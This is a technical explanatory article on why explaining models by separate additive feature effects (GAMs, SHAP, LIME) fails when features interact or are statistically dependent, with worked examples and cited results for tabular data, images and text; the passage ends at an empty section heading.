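# Feature Dependence and the Limits of Explaining Models by Separate Feature Effects, in Tables, Images and Text

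## What does it mean to explain a model by separate effects of its features?

A machine-learning model takes a description of a case and returns a prediction, such as a price for a house, the probability that a patient will die, or a label for a photograph. The parts of that description are the model's features. In a table they are the columns, in an image they may be single pixels or small patches, and in a text they are words or tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Most accurate models combine their features in ways too complicated to follow by inspection, so researchers have developed methods for explaining them in simpler terms. Many of these methods assign each feature its own effect and add the effects up.

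Explaining a model by separate effects of its features often works for tables but works much less well for pixels and words, for two reasons. The model may respond to features in combination, so that no feature has a fixed effect. The features may also carry overlapping information, so that the data don't determine which of them to credit.

### Models that are sums of curves

Some models really are sums of separate effects. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, introduced the class that now goes by the name GAM. With K features, it has the form

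g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

E[y] is the expected value of the target for a case with these feature values, and β is a constant. Each f depends on only one feature, and the later literature calls it a shape function. It can have any shape, including bends and jumps, but it averages zero over the data, so β is the baseline.

The link function g sets the scale on which the effects add. For a house price, g can leave the number unchanged. For a probability, a plain sum could fall below 0 or rise above 1, so modellers usually take g to be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The effects are then separate on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. For example, a feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

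*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) fits GAMs in which a small neural network computes each shape function. One example predicts house prices in California. The curve for median income rises in a roughly straight line where data are plentiful, and the curve for longitude jumps sharply around the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. The prediction for a district is the constant plus the value of each curve for that district.

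People like this because the contribution of income is the same whatever the longitude, so a reader can study one plot at a time. With few features, the whole model fits on a page. Another advantage, which Agarwal and colleagues stress, is that the plots describe exactly how the model computes its prediction, whereas most explanations are approximations.

Even these plots can be hard to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied 144 of them with 57 participants and found that the number of kinks in a curve predicted how much mental effort people reported, though reported effort is not the same as correct understanding. Nobody can take in hundreds of curves at once, either. Each feature also has to mean something by itself. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say this is true of tabular data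 but not of raw data such as images and text, where a single pixel or word is not useful on its own.

### One number per feature

For a single prediction, a GAM's curves reduce to a list of numbers. Agarwal and colleagues show such lists for two people with different credit scores. A long credit history raises one person's score, while frequent use of credit and a heavy instalment burden lower the other's. A number that measures a feature's contribution to one prediction or to a model's performance is called an attribution.

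Other methods produce attributions for models that are not sums of separate feature effects. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which blanks out random sets of words or image patches in one input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's weights are the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which reveals the feature values one at a time, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages the change from each feature over all possible orders.

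### Two assumptions

Such numbers or curves are the separate effects they look like only if two conditions hold. Discussions of "correlated features" tend not to distinguish the two conditions.

One condition is that the function should be additive, meaning that it is a sum of one-feature functions. A function that is not additive contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature varies with the value of another. The other condition is that the features should be statistically independent, meaning that knowing one of them does not change what is likely for the others. Correlation is the linear form of dependence, so features can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Interactions are a property of the function regardless of the data it is applied to, while dependence is present in a dataset before anyone fits a model to it.

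The definition of a GAM requires only additivity, so it applies to any data. But a reader who interprets the income curve as "the effect of income, other things equal" also assumes that income can change while other things stay equal, and that no very different set of curves would fit the data equally well. Both assumptions rely on the features being independent.

Lundberg and Lee list feature independence and model linearity as separate, optional simplifications, and note that without them the order in which SHAP reveals the features matters. The model doesn't have to be linear for the order to stop mattering. If the features are independent, it is enough for the model to be a sum of one-feature functions, even curved ones, because each feature then produces the same shift in every order. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König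 and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats ignoring dependence and ignoring interactions as two different mistakes.

The California data contain both interaction and dependence. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, measured how much each feature helps to predict the price. Longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but very useful in combination with the other features, an interaction that arises because it takes both coordinates to fix a place. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone but, because of dependence, adds little once the coordinates are known. The accuracy figures of Agarwal and colleagues are consistent with these findings. Their additive model had an error of 0.562 on these data, against 0.728 for linear regression and 0.492 for an unrestricted neural network. On hospital mortality data, by contrast,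 the additive model and the unrestricted network were almost equally accurate.

### An additive function

A small example shows that the two conditions are completely separate. In it, every feature is 0 or 1, like the absence or presence of a word, and takes each value half the time.

A first example is the function x₁ + x₂ with independent features. The output is 1 higher on average when x₁ = 1 than when x₁ = 0, and the difference is the same if x₂ is held fixed. Each feature accounts for half of the output's variance. "Separate effects" has its ordinary meaning here, and with enough data, any sensible fitting method will recover these two effects and no others.

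If the function stays the same but the two features are identical, so that x₁ = x₂ in every case, the output differs by 2 between cases with x₁ = 1 and cases with x₁ = 0. We can no longer hold x₂ fixed to see what x₁ does alone. The additive functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁, 2x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ are all perfectly accurate on the cases that occur, but they give x₁ effects of 1, 2, 0 and 5 respectively.

Hastie and Tibshirani noted from the start that the best additive fit is unique, but its individual functions need not be when the features depend on one another. This matters a good deal for explanation, though they added that it matters less for prediction. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, discuss the same case of two identical features and show that a fitting method designed to remove redundancy will keep one of them arbitrarily. The general condition,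 in which functions of other features can approximate a function of one feature, is called concurvity.

When features are dependent but not identical, the curves are still uniquely determined, at least with unlimited data, but it remains unclear how to divide credit between the features. König and colleagues imagine an exam in which doing the homework adds 4 points and studying for ten hours adds another 4. Half the students do the homework, half study for ten hours, and 75% do either both or neither. The variance of the scores is 12. Homework alone explains 9 of it, and so does studying alone. These shares correctly describe how well each feature predicts the score by itself, but they can't be a division of credit because they add up to 150% of the variance.

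### A function with an interaction

The AND of d features is 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A detector for a fixed phrase behaves like this, since it should respond only when every word is present. If the features are again independent, how much of AND can a sum of one-feature functions capture?

To find out, write each feature as xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, where sᵢ is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. AND is the product of the features, so for two of them

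x₁x₂ = (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)/4 = 1/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4

For d features, the product expands into 2^d terms, one for each subset of the features, each with coefficient 1/2^d. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) also illustrates such expansions with the two-feature AND.

With independent fair inputs, the products of the s's are uncorrelated with each other and each has variance 1. The variance of the whole function is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant, a standard result that O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. For AND, the variance is (2^d − 1)/4^d.

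An additive model can use only some of these terms. Any function of a single binary feature is a constant plus a multiple of its s, so the model has the d single-feature terms to work with and nothing else. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the best fit keeps those d terms exactly as they stand. Together they have variance d/4^d, and the share of the variance that the best additive fit explains is

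d/(2^d − 1)

That is 67% for two features, 43% for three and about 1% for ten. For two features the fit looks like this:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

The fit is off by a quarter everywhere, which is crude but usable. When there are ten features and all are present, the true output is 1, but the fit gives 11/1024, about 0.01.

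Some interactions do less damage than this. O'Donnell's notes give the expansion of a majority vote among three features, and its single-feature terms account for 75% of the variance, compared with 43% for the AND of three. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, is at the other extreme. It has no single-feature terms, so its best additive fit is a constant.

A link function can also absorb some interactions. AND is true when the number of features present exceeds d − 1/2, so a GAM on the log-odds scale can approximate it arbitrarily closely by starting from a very low baseline and adding the same large amount for each feature present. The curves are then accurate, but they don't give a simple answer to what a feature does to the probability, because it has almost no effect until all the others are present. No increasing link function can absorb the interaction in XOR.

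The inaccuracy can be harder to see in attributions than in curves, because SHAP values always add up to the output when combined with the average output. For the AND of two independent features, both present, the average output is 1/4 and each feature receives 3/8, for a total of 1. Removing either feature would lower the output from 1 to 0, although someone might infer from the attributions that it would drop by only 3/8. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has a corresponding weakness, since there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input being explained.

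### When dependence hides the interaction

The remaining combination is AND with features that always occur together. The only cases are "all present" and "all absent", and AND equals x₁ in both, so an additive model is perfectly accurate. However, its weights are not unique. It can put all the weight on x₁ or on x₂, divide it equally among all d features, or use any other weights that sum to 1. The interaction also can't be detected from these data, because AND, OR and the average of the features are equal in both cases. They would differ if someone removed one feature from the "all present" case, giving 0, 1 and 1 − 1/d.

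So an additive explanation is inaccurate when features interact and ambiguous when they are dependent. A good additive fit to dependent data is also weak evidence that the function is additive. In the two-feature case, the additive share of AND is 67% if the features agree half the time, as independent ones do. It rises to 80% if they agree 75% of the time and 100% if they always agree. Dependence can also lower the share, to 57% for features that agree only a quarter of the time.

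Scores of predictive power do not solve this problem. König and colleagues construct two situations, each with two normally distributed features. In the first, the features are independent and the target is their sum. In the second, the features have a correlation of 0.5 and the target is their sum plus a strong interaction, √6 times their product. In both, each feature alone explains exactly half of the target's variance and the pair explains all of it. The scores are the same because the interaction in the second situation adds as much joint predictive power as the overlap between the features removes.

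Dependence can also create an apparent interaction. *On the Ambiguity of Interaction and Nonlinear Main Effects* (Matuschek and Kliegl, 2015) reanalyses survey data on 7,748 young Americans, relating the years of education they expected to complete to their mothers' and fathers' education. The two parents' education had a correlation of about 0.67. The interaction was clearly positive in a model with a straight-line effect for each parent plus a product term. Two educated parents seemed to count for more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction became clearly negative when squared terms were added for each parent, and it vanished when the parents' effects could curve freely. When two features rise and fall together, their product behaves much like the square of either one, so a model can use one term in place of the other. Matuschek and Kliegl conclude that no statistical method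 alone can tell an interaction from curved effects in such data, and that doing so requires an experiment in which the researcher makes the features independent.

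## Can a single pixel have an effect of its own?

Photographs can be stored as a table with one row per photograph and one column per pixel, and a researcher can fit a GAM to that table. For greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, the model would have 9,216 curves, each showing the effect of one pixel's brightness. Those curves would be poor explanations because photographs violate both conditions. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, and what a pixel contributes to recognising an object depends on the pixels around it.

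### Neighbouring pixels

In photographs of natural scenes, the brightness values of adjacent pixels have a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation weakens as the pixels get further apart, as Simoncelli and Olshausen showed in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (2001) with scatterplots for three distances. In *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, Randono (2025) computed covariances for STL-10, a varied set of photographs, after reducing them to 96 by 96 grey pixels. The covariance falls with distance at about the same rate in every direction and hardly depends on where in the image the two pixels lie. The average and spread of brightness are also almost the same at every position, though pixels near the top are slightly lighter. When Randono generated images with the same averages and spreads but with independent pixels, they looked like television static.

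How fast the correlation between pixels falls with separation, and so how much information a pixel shares with its neighbours, depends on the scene and on the camera's distance from it. Tkačik, Garrigan and colleagues (2011), in *Natural images from the birthplace of the human eye*, analysed 23 photographs of the same grass in Botswana, taken from different distances. The correlation fell to zero by a separation of 256 pixels, and it fell faster in photographs taken from further away, where a clump of grass covers fewer pixels. Khajehabdollahi, Martius and Levina (2021), in *Assessing aesthetics of generated abstract images using correlation structure*, found that the correlation falls faster in pictures of foliage, flowers and animals than in pictures of land and water.

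*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reviews Ruderman's explanation of the pattern, which treats an image as a collage of objects. Pixels in the same object are about equally correlated at any distance, while pixels in different objects are uncorrelated. The overall correlation falls with distance because distant pixels are less likely to belong to the same object. On this account, the figure of 0.9 is an average over many closely matching pairs inside objects and a few pairs that straddle a border and may not match at all.

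A correlation of 0.9 means that one neighbour explains 81% of a pixel's variance. If pixels two steps apart have a correlation of 0.81, the left and right neighbours together explain 90%, and the pixels above and below can only add to that. People can use this overlap too. Simoncelli and Olshausen describe an experiment in which Kersten (1987) asked people to fill in missing pixels in images with 16 grey levels. A completely unpredictable pixel would carry 4 bits. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated about 1.4 bits, equivalent to a choice between two or three equally likely levels. Most of the overlap seems to involve pairs of pixels. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) estimated that two-pixel correlations account for an information redundancy of 50% in natural images, and that three-pixel correlations add only 4%.

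This is why removing one pixel barely changes a prediction. Suppose we replace a pixel with the best guess from its neighbours. If the neighbours explain 90% of the variance, the guess is typically off by about a third of the pixel's standard deviation, and only one of 9,216 pixels changes. Retraining the model without the pixel would also barely affect its accuracy, because the neighbours contain most of the same information. By both measures, nearly every pixel has an effect close to zero, even though the pixels together completely determine the prediction.

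However, a classifier can still be sensitive to a single pixel when the neighbouring pixels make it redundant. Attackers have changed the labels some classifiers assign by setting one well-chosen pixel to an extreme value. Such a value is implausible given the neighbouring pixels, so the attack shows how the classifier behaves on images a camera would practically never produce. It doesn't show that the pixel carried much information in the original photograph.

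Randono found that an image's pixels are correlated, but that the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image are almost uncorrelated. Describing the image by these strengths instead of its pixels still doesn't make the features independent. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues note that natural images remain recognisable after all correlations between pairs of pixels are removed, because relations among three or more pixels survive. Much of what makes a picture recognisable is therefore dependence that correlation coefficients don't measure.

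### Sums over pixels when objects can move

Pixels also interact, and a short argument shows how severe the interactions must be. A picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog if the dog stands a little further to the left, so a classifier should give the same output for both. To make this exact, suppose the output stays the same under every cyclic shift, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Suppose also that the function is additive:

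F(x) = β + Σₚ fₚ(xₚ)

Here p runs over the positions in the image. Now take a blank image in which every pixel has the value a, and change the pixel at position p to v. The output changes by fₚ(v) − fₚ(a). Changing the pixel at position q instead produces a shifted copy of the same image, so the output must be the same, which means that

fₚ(v) − fₚ(a) = f_q(v) − f_q(a)

This holds for every v, so the curves at p and q differ only by a constant. With the constants moved into β, a single curve f serves for all positions, and

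F(x) = β + Σₚ f(xₚ) = β + Σᵥ Nᵥ f(v)

where Nᵥ is the number of pixels with the value v. These counts are the image's histogram, and the output depends on nothing else. Scrambling the pixels leaves the histogram as it was, so the model gives a photograph and its scrambled version the same output.

A collection of photographs is unlikely to contain a blank image with one dot, so an additive model might be invariant to shifts on realistic images only. Even then, its output on those images depends only on the histogram, although the individual curves can differ. If all n shifts of a photograph produce the same output, that output equals the average over the shifts. Each pixel value occupies every position exactly once during the n shifts, so the average is β + Σₚ f̄(xₚ), where f̄ is the average of the n curves.

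An increasing link function doesn't help, because an output that stays the same on one scale stays the same on the other. For a classifier with many labels, the argument applies to the difference between the scores of any two labels.

The result means the model cannot recognise anything by its shape, because horizontal and vertical stripes can have identical histograms, and so can a line and a scattering of dots. The model can still use overall brightness and contrast. If each pixel's colour counts as one feature, it can also use the proportions of the colours, which may be enough to distinguish a forest from a desert.

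Real classifiers are never perfectly indifferent to shifts, but dropping that requirement does not rescue the additive model when objects can appear anywhere. Consider images with four pixels in a row, two of them bright, and the task of deciding whether the bright pixels are adjacent. In 1100 and 0011 they are, and in 1010 and 0101 they are not (if the first and last pixels don't count as neighbours, 0101 and 1010 are still separate, so nothing changes). Each of these two pairs of images contains every position once bright and once dark. For any additive function, therefore,

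F(1100) + F(0011) = F(1010) + F(0101)

The two images on the left can't both be above a threshold while the two on the right are both below it. This is XOR again, because in these four images the task amounts to checking whether the first two pixels differ.

### Centred images

The argument is much weaker when position has a meaning. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digits have been scaled to a similar size and centred. Ink in the middle of the image is therefore evidence for a 1 and against a 0, much as a value in a table column would be. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of the raw pixels gets about 92% of the digits right. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position and combine the results over many layers, exceed 99%.

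CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of raw pixels labels only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of that success probably comes from backgrounds, such as the blue around ships and aeroplanes. Good convolutional networks label well over 90% correctly.

An attribution method has more freedom than a GAM, because it can give the same pixel a different number in every image. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied whether that freedom is enough. Their test sets all features to zero, reveals a subset, and compares the change in the output with the sum of the subset's attributions. The function they tested splits the features into three equal groups and adds two products, one containing the first and second groups and the other containing the second and third. They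 proved a lower bound on the error of any list of attributions, totalled over all subsets, and calculated that this bound grows exponentially with the number of features.

The calculation involves no data distribution, so the result concerns interaction between features, although they describe it as a result about highly correlated features. The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of subsets. With d features, all present, giving every feature an attribution of zero produces a total error of 2^(d/3 + 1) over 2^d subsets, so the average error per subset shrinks as d increases. Most subsets complete neither product and leave the output at zero. The errors are concentrated in the few subsets that complete a product, including the full input, where the output is 2 and the attributions add up to 0. The full input is the one that needs explaining, so the limitation is real, but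 the growth of the total error exaggerates it.

### How large do the pieces have to be?

A sum of separate effects can work better if the features are larger than single pixels. *INAM* (Hüls, Perschewski and Stober) replaces the pixels with 256 small templates learned during training. The model slides each template over the image and keeps only the strength of the best match, wherever it occurs. A neural additive model then gives each template a curve for every label, which converts the match strength into a contribution to that label's score. One template learned from MNIST looks like an arch, and a strong match to it raises the scores for 2 and 3.

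The model is additive in the match strengths but not in the pixels, because a match depends on many pixels at once and taking the best one is itself an interaction. That is how it can ignore position and still respond to shape. The accuracies are:

| Dataset | INAM | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.20% | 93.85% (linear model) |
| Colorectal tissue | 87.25% | 87.40% (earlier texture-based model) |
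| CIFAR-10 photographs | 60.18% | 93.57% (ResNet110, a deep convolutional network) |

Hüls and colleagues conclude that the method works when the patterns in a dataset vary little. The arch of one handwritten 2 looks much like the arch of another, and tissue slides of the same type resemble each other, but a fixed template won't match cats in different poses.

Their training procedure also penalises mathematical overlap between templates to try to avoid interaction between features, but the penalty can't ensure this. The match strengths of two templates with no overlap may still rise and fall together across the images, and even independent match strengths may interact in determining the right label. In the experiments, the penalty made the templates only slightly more distinct and reduced accuracy a little.

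BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019), uses small square patches of the image itself. A deep network processes each patch separately and computes a score for each of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The model then averages the scores over all patches, regardless of position. This is the formula from the shift argument, with patches in place of pixels. BagNet can't use the arrangement of distant parts, but pixels within a patch can interact in any way the network can learn.

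With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet was about as accurate as AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of the images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50, the convolutional network BagNet is based on. Each of the larger patches covers about 2% of a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, so a sum over small pieces came surprisingly close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network of its time.

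Later models have widened the gap. The vision transformer that You and colleagues use has an error of 9.7% on ImageNet-S, a dataset derived from ImageNet, so its first guess is right for about 90% of images. That is a much stricter test than having the right label among five guesses.

The size of the pieces only partly explains how accurate a model is. On CIFAR-10, INAM's templates measure 15 by 15 pixels and cover 22% of the image, a far larger share than BagNet's patches, yet INAM does poorly even with only ten labels. The difference is that INAM compares each piece with a fixed template, whereas BagNet passes it through a deep network that can recognise an eye or a patch of fur in many forms. A sum over patches can be accurate if a complicated function handles each patch, but then the patch scores alone don't explain that function.

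*Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan) builds every curve of a GAM from a shared set of about 100 basic curves, which keeps the model small when there are many features. For photographs of birds, the features are 278 named attributes, such as orange legs or a needle-shaped beak. A ResNet-50 first processes the photograph, then simple classifiers score each attribute at every location and keep its highest score. The additive model only maps these attribute scores to a species.

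On CUB, a dataset with 200 bird species, the additive model gets 76.83% right, and an unrestricted neural network given the same attributes gets 76.84%. Even a linear model gets 74.51%. On iNaturalist Birds, which has 1,486 species, the additive model gets 42.27% and the unrestricted network 45.84%, but adding interactions between pairs of attributes raises the additive model's score to 46.84%. Most of the interactions between pixels evidently happen inside the attribute detectors, so little is left for the final step to combine. The additive model's curves show exactly how much a striped wing counts towards each species, but they don't show which pixels made the detector respond to stripes. Radenovic and colleagues leave applying their models directly to pixels for future work.

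## Can a single word have a fixed effect on a language model's output?

A word means more on its own than a pixel does. "Excellent" in a review is evidence that the reviewer was pleased, so a model could reasonably give it a fixed positive weight. Adding up such weights works well for some tasks, even though the contribution of many words depends on other words.

### Words that change each other's effect

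The simplest case is negation. "Very good" and "not bad" are praise, while "very bad" and "not good" are criticism. In any model that adds up one weight per word,

F(very good) + F(not bad) = F(very bad) + F(not good)

because both sides contain the same four words. This is XOR again, so no threshold on the score can separate the praise from the criticism. Giving each word a different weight at each position doesn't help, because every word also has the same position on both sides.

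If a model gives each word one weight, its score depends only on how often each word occurs, just as the shift-invariant pixel model depended only on the histogram. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard name "bag of words" for methods that use only these counts. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same word counts, so they get the same score.

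Giving a word a different weight at each position would distinguish those two sentences, but this fails when a word refers back to another. "Ann loved it, Bob hated it, and I agree with Ann" is a positive verdict. Changing the final name to Bob makes it negative, as does swapping the first two names, but doing both keeps it positive. The final name therefore has no fixed effect, even though its position stays the same.

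In idioms, words don't contribute their usual meanings. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) gives a pair of sentences with nearly the same words. In one, an office worker "hit the bottle", meaning that he drank, and in the other, a manager hit a worker with a bottle.

Being additive and ignoring word order are different limitations. A neural network that takes word counts as input can learn that "good" counts against a film when "not" is also present, but it still can't distinguish the two sentences about the dog. Many bag-of-words models also count pairs of adjacent words, which gives "not good" its own weight but doesn't help with "not a particularly good film".

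### Words that occur together

Besides interacting, words are statistically dependent. Grammar makes a noun likely after "the", "San" often comes before "Francisco", and a rare name that has occurred once in an article is likely to occur again.

Words that often occur together don't necessarily change each other's effect on a model's output. A classifier for travel articles can add one weight for "San" and another for "Francisco", even though the two words often occur together. Words can also change each other's effect without occurring together often, as "not" reverses the meaning of "good" regardless of how frequent the pair is. In most idioms, the words occur together unusually often and also mean something different in combination.

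### How far word counts go

*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compared linear models of weighted word counts with transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers trained every model on labelled examples from each of 22 datasets. The scores below are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. RoBERTa is a small transformer, and Llama 3.1 is a larger one with 8 billion parameters.

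| Dataset | Words per text | Best linear model | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (topic) | 96 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| AG News (topic) | 37 | 91.8 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Yelp reviews (sentiment) | 132 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| SST-2 film reviews (sentiment) | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| TREC (type of question) | 10 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Word counts identify topics easily because an article about hockey contains many hockey words. Sentiment is harder, but the gap is much smaller for long Yelp reviews than for the short texts of SST-2. Two datasets are too few to establish why, but statistical dependence is a plausible reason. A long review contains many overlapping clues to its verdict, so misreading a few negations hardly matters, whereas the sentiment of a single sentence may depend on one negation.

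 The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) tested an even simpler method, Naive Bayes, against much newer language models. Naive Bayes adds up one term per word, based on how much more often the word occurs under one label than under the others. It treats words as independent once the label is known, hence "naive". Their version also counted word pairs and learned from about 10,000 labelled texts. On AG News, it got 89.1% right, against 89.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model given only instructions, and models with up to a trillion parameters did no better. But on the sentiment of Amazon reviews, Naive Bayes got 88.2% right and the best language models got 98.0%.

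The tie on AG News is partly due to the labelled examples, since an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them reached 93.3%. The large gap on Amazon reviews may also be misleading, because the language models had probably been trained on those public reviews. On a sentiment dataset where that was less likely, Naive Bayes scored higher, at 81.7% to 73.0%.

A language model can be as accurate as an additive model without being additive itself, because two models can label the same articles correctly and still respond differently when someone deletes a word.

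### Scrambled sentences

A more direct test is to shuffle the words and see whether the output changes. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this in *Out of Order* with BERT, an early transformer, and two of its variants. They took sentences or sentence pairs that the models had classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Task | Still correct after shuffling |
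|---|---|
| Does this passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 84% |
| Do these two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 83% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 76% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 51% |

Pham and colleagues also computed LIME attributions before and after shuffling. The average size of a word's attribution barely changed, except on CoLA and RTE. However, they chose examples that the model had classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, which favours texts where order doesn't matter.

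Even if word order had no effect on a model's output, the effects of individual words would not necessarily be additive. A shuffled sentence still contains both "not" and "good", and the output can depend on that combination wherever the two words appear.

Models may also ignore word order because few of their training examples require it. Among the pairs of questions in QQP that contain exactly the same words, 80% have the same meaning. The PAWS dataset corrects this with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT trained on QQP alone classified 33% of the PAWS pairs correctly, about what it would get by answering "same meaning" every time. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) reports a similar 32.9% for BERT and 28.2% for a bag-of-words model. After training on 12,000 PAWS pairs as well, BERT reached 85%, while a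 bag-of-words model failed to learn the task.

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words within each sentence used to train models before they learned any particular task. The resulting models still did well on many tasks. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to statistics about which words occur together, so dependence between words can supply much of the information a classifier needs. But in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), full scrambling reduced two multilingual models' accuracy at predicting hidden words to nearly zero in every language tested.

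Larger models show the same variation between tasks. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, gave three models their own worked solutions with all the words shuffled and required an immediate answer. On competition mathematics, two of the models lost almost no accuracy and the third fell from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, the three fell from 56% to 0.3%, from 50% to 31% and from 63% to 27%. A shuffled mathematical solution often still contains the final number, which a model can pick out, but the words of a program have to be in order.

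Word order also affects the models' internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much different models agree on which sentences are alike. Agreement was 0.47 for intact sentences and 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but only 0.22 when it received scrambled sentences. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, so the dependence on order develops as the models combine words.

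### Can a transformer add up words at all?

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can't represent an additive model, whatever its training data. The proof depends on how attention works. A transformer turns each token into a vector. An attention layer gives every token a score, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. Later steps turn this average into an output, such as the log-odds that a review is positive.

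Now take a text that consists of the word "perfect" k times. All k tokens have the same vector v and the same score, so each has a weight of 1/k, and the average is

(1/k)v + (1/k)v + … + (1/k)v = v

The result doesn't depend on k, so the output is the same for one "perfect" as for thirty. This holds in every further layer, because each layer maps identical vectors to identical vectors. An additive model, however, adds the weight of "perfect" at each new position. The two models can agree only if all weights after the first position are zero, so they can share only constants and functions of the first token.

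The proof requires the additive formula to hold for texts of different lengths. It also leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position. Leemann and colleagues argue that including them would make little practical difference, because the network would have to undo the attention weights for an enormous number of possible texts.

That argument is weaker than the proof. BERT puts a special marker token at the start of every text, and the proof treats it as an ordinary token. Suppose the marker is always present and all attention scores are equal. In a text of n words, the marker receives 1/(n + 1) of the attention, and the attention-weighted average can also include the sum of the word weights divided by n + 1. Dividing the second number by the first gives the sum. A large enough network can approximate this division for all texts up to a given length, without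 handling each text separately. So a transformer with a marker can be almost exactly additive, though training may not produce such a model.

Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts made from ten words with known weights. "Perfect", for example, added 1.5 to the log-odds. When they repeated "perfect" more times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while a plain neural network's output roughly followed the correct straight line, rising by 1.5 with each repetition. The transformers' SHAP values were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones, as one would expect if a nearly fixed total is divided among more tokens.

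But texts made up entirely of "perfect" are off-distribution. Only one word in twenty was "perfect" in the training texts, so about one in 3.2 million random five-word texts would contain nothing else. On ordinary texts from the same source, a linear model imitated the transformers with a mean squared error of 0.20 to 0.51. The true log-odds have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs varied about as much, the linear model missed only 4% to 9% of the variation.

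Work on larger models suggests that repeating a word still has an effect, but a diminishing one. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that when a fixed opening precedes a repeated token, the final representation approaches that of the token alone as the repetitions increase, even with common positional encodings. For short lists, Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, could read the number of repetitions, from 3 to 15, almost perfectly from the internal activations of a small Llama model, even though the model gave the wrong count when asked.

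### Texts of fixed length

Many attribution methods replace a removed word with a neutral mask token, so the text's length stays at n. Leemann and colleagues' argument doesn't apply in this case. If all attention scores are equal, every token has a weight of 1/n, and multiplying the average by the constant n turns it into a sum. If the mask vector is zero, two "perfect" tokens among masks contribute exactly twice as much as one. Even the simplified transformer can therefore represent any model with one weight per word.

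However, the scores in a trained transformer need not be equal. If "perfect" has a higher score than the mask, masking "perfect" increases the share of every other word, so the words interact. Measurements are needed to determine whether a particular model is close to additive on masked texts.

The theorem also concerns a single set of weights for all texts, whereas LIME fits new weights to each text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes linear surrogates fitted to individual examples as widely used for language models. If no word appears twice in a text, deleting words can't create a repetition, so the contradiction in the proof can't arise. The theorem is a reason to doubt these explanations, but it doesn't rule them out.

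### Two scores for each word

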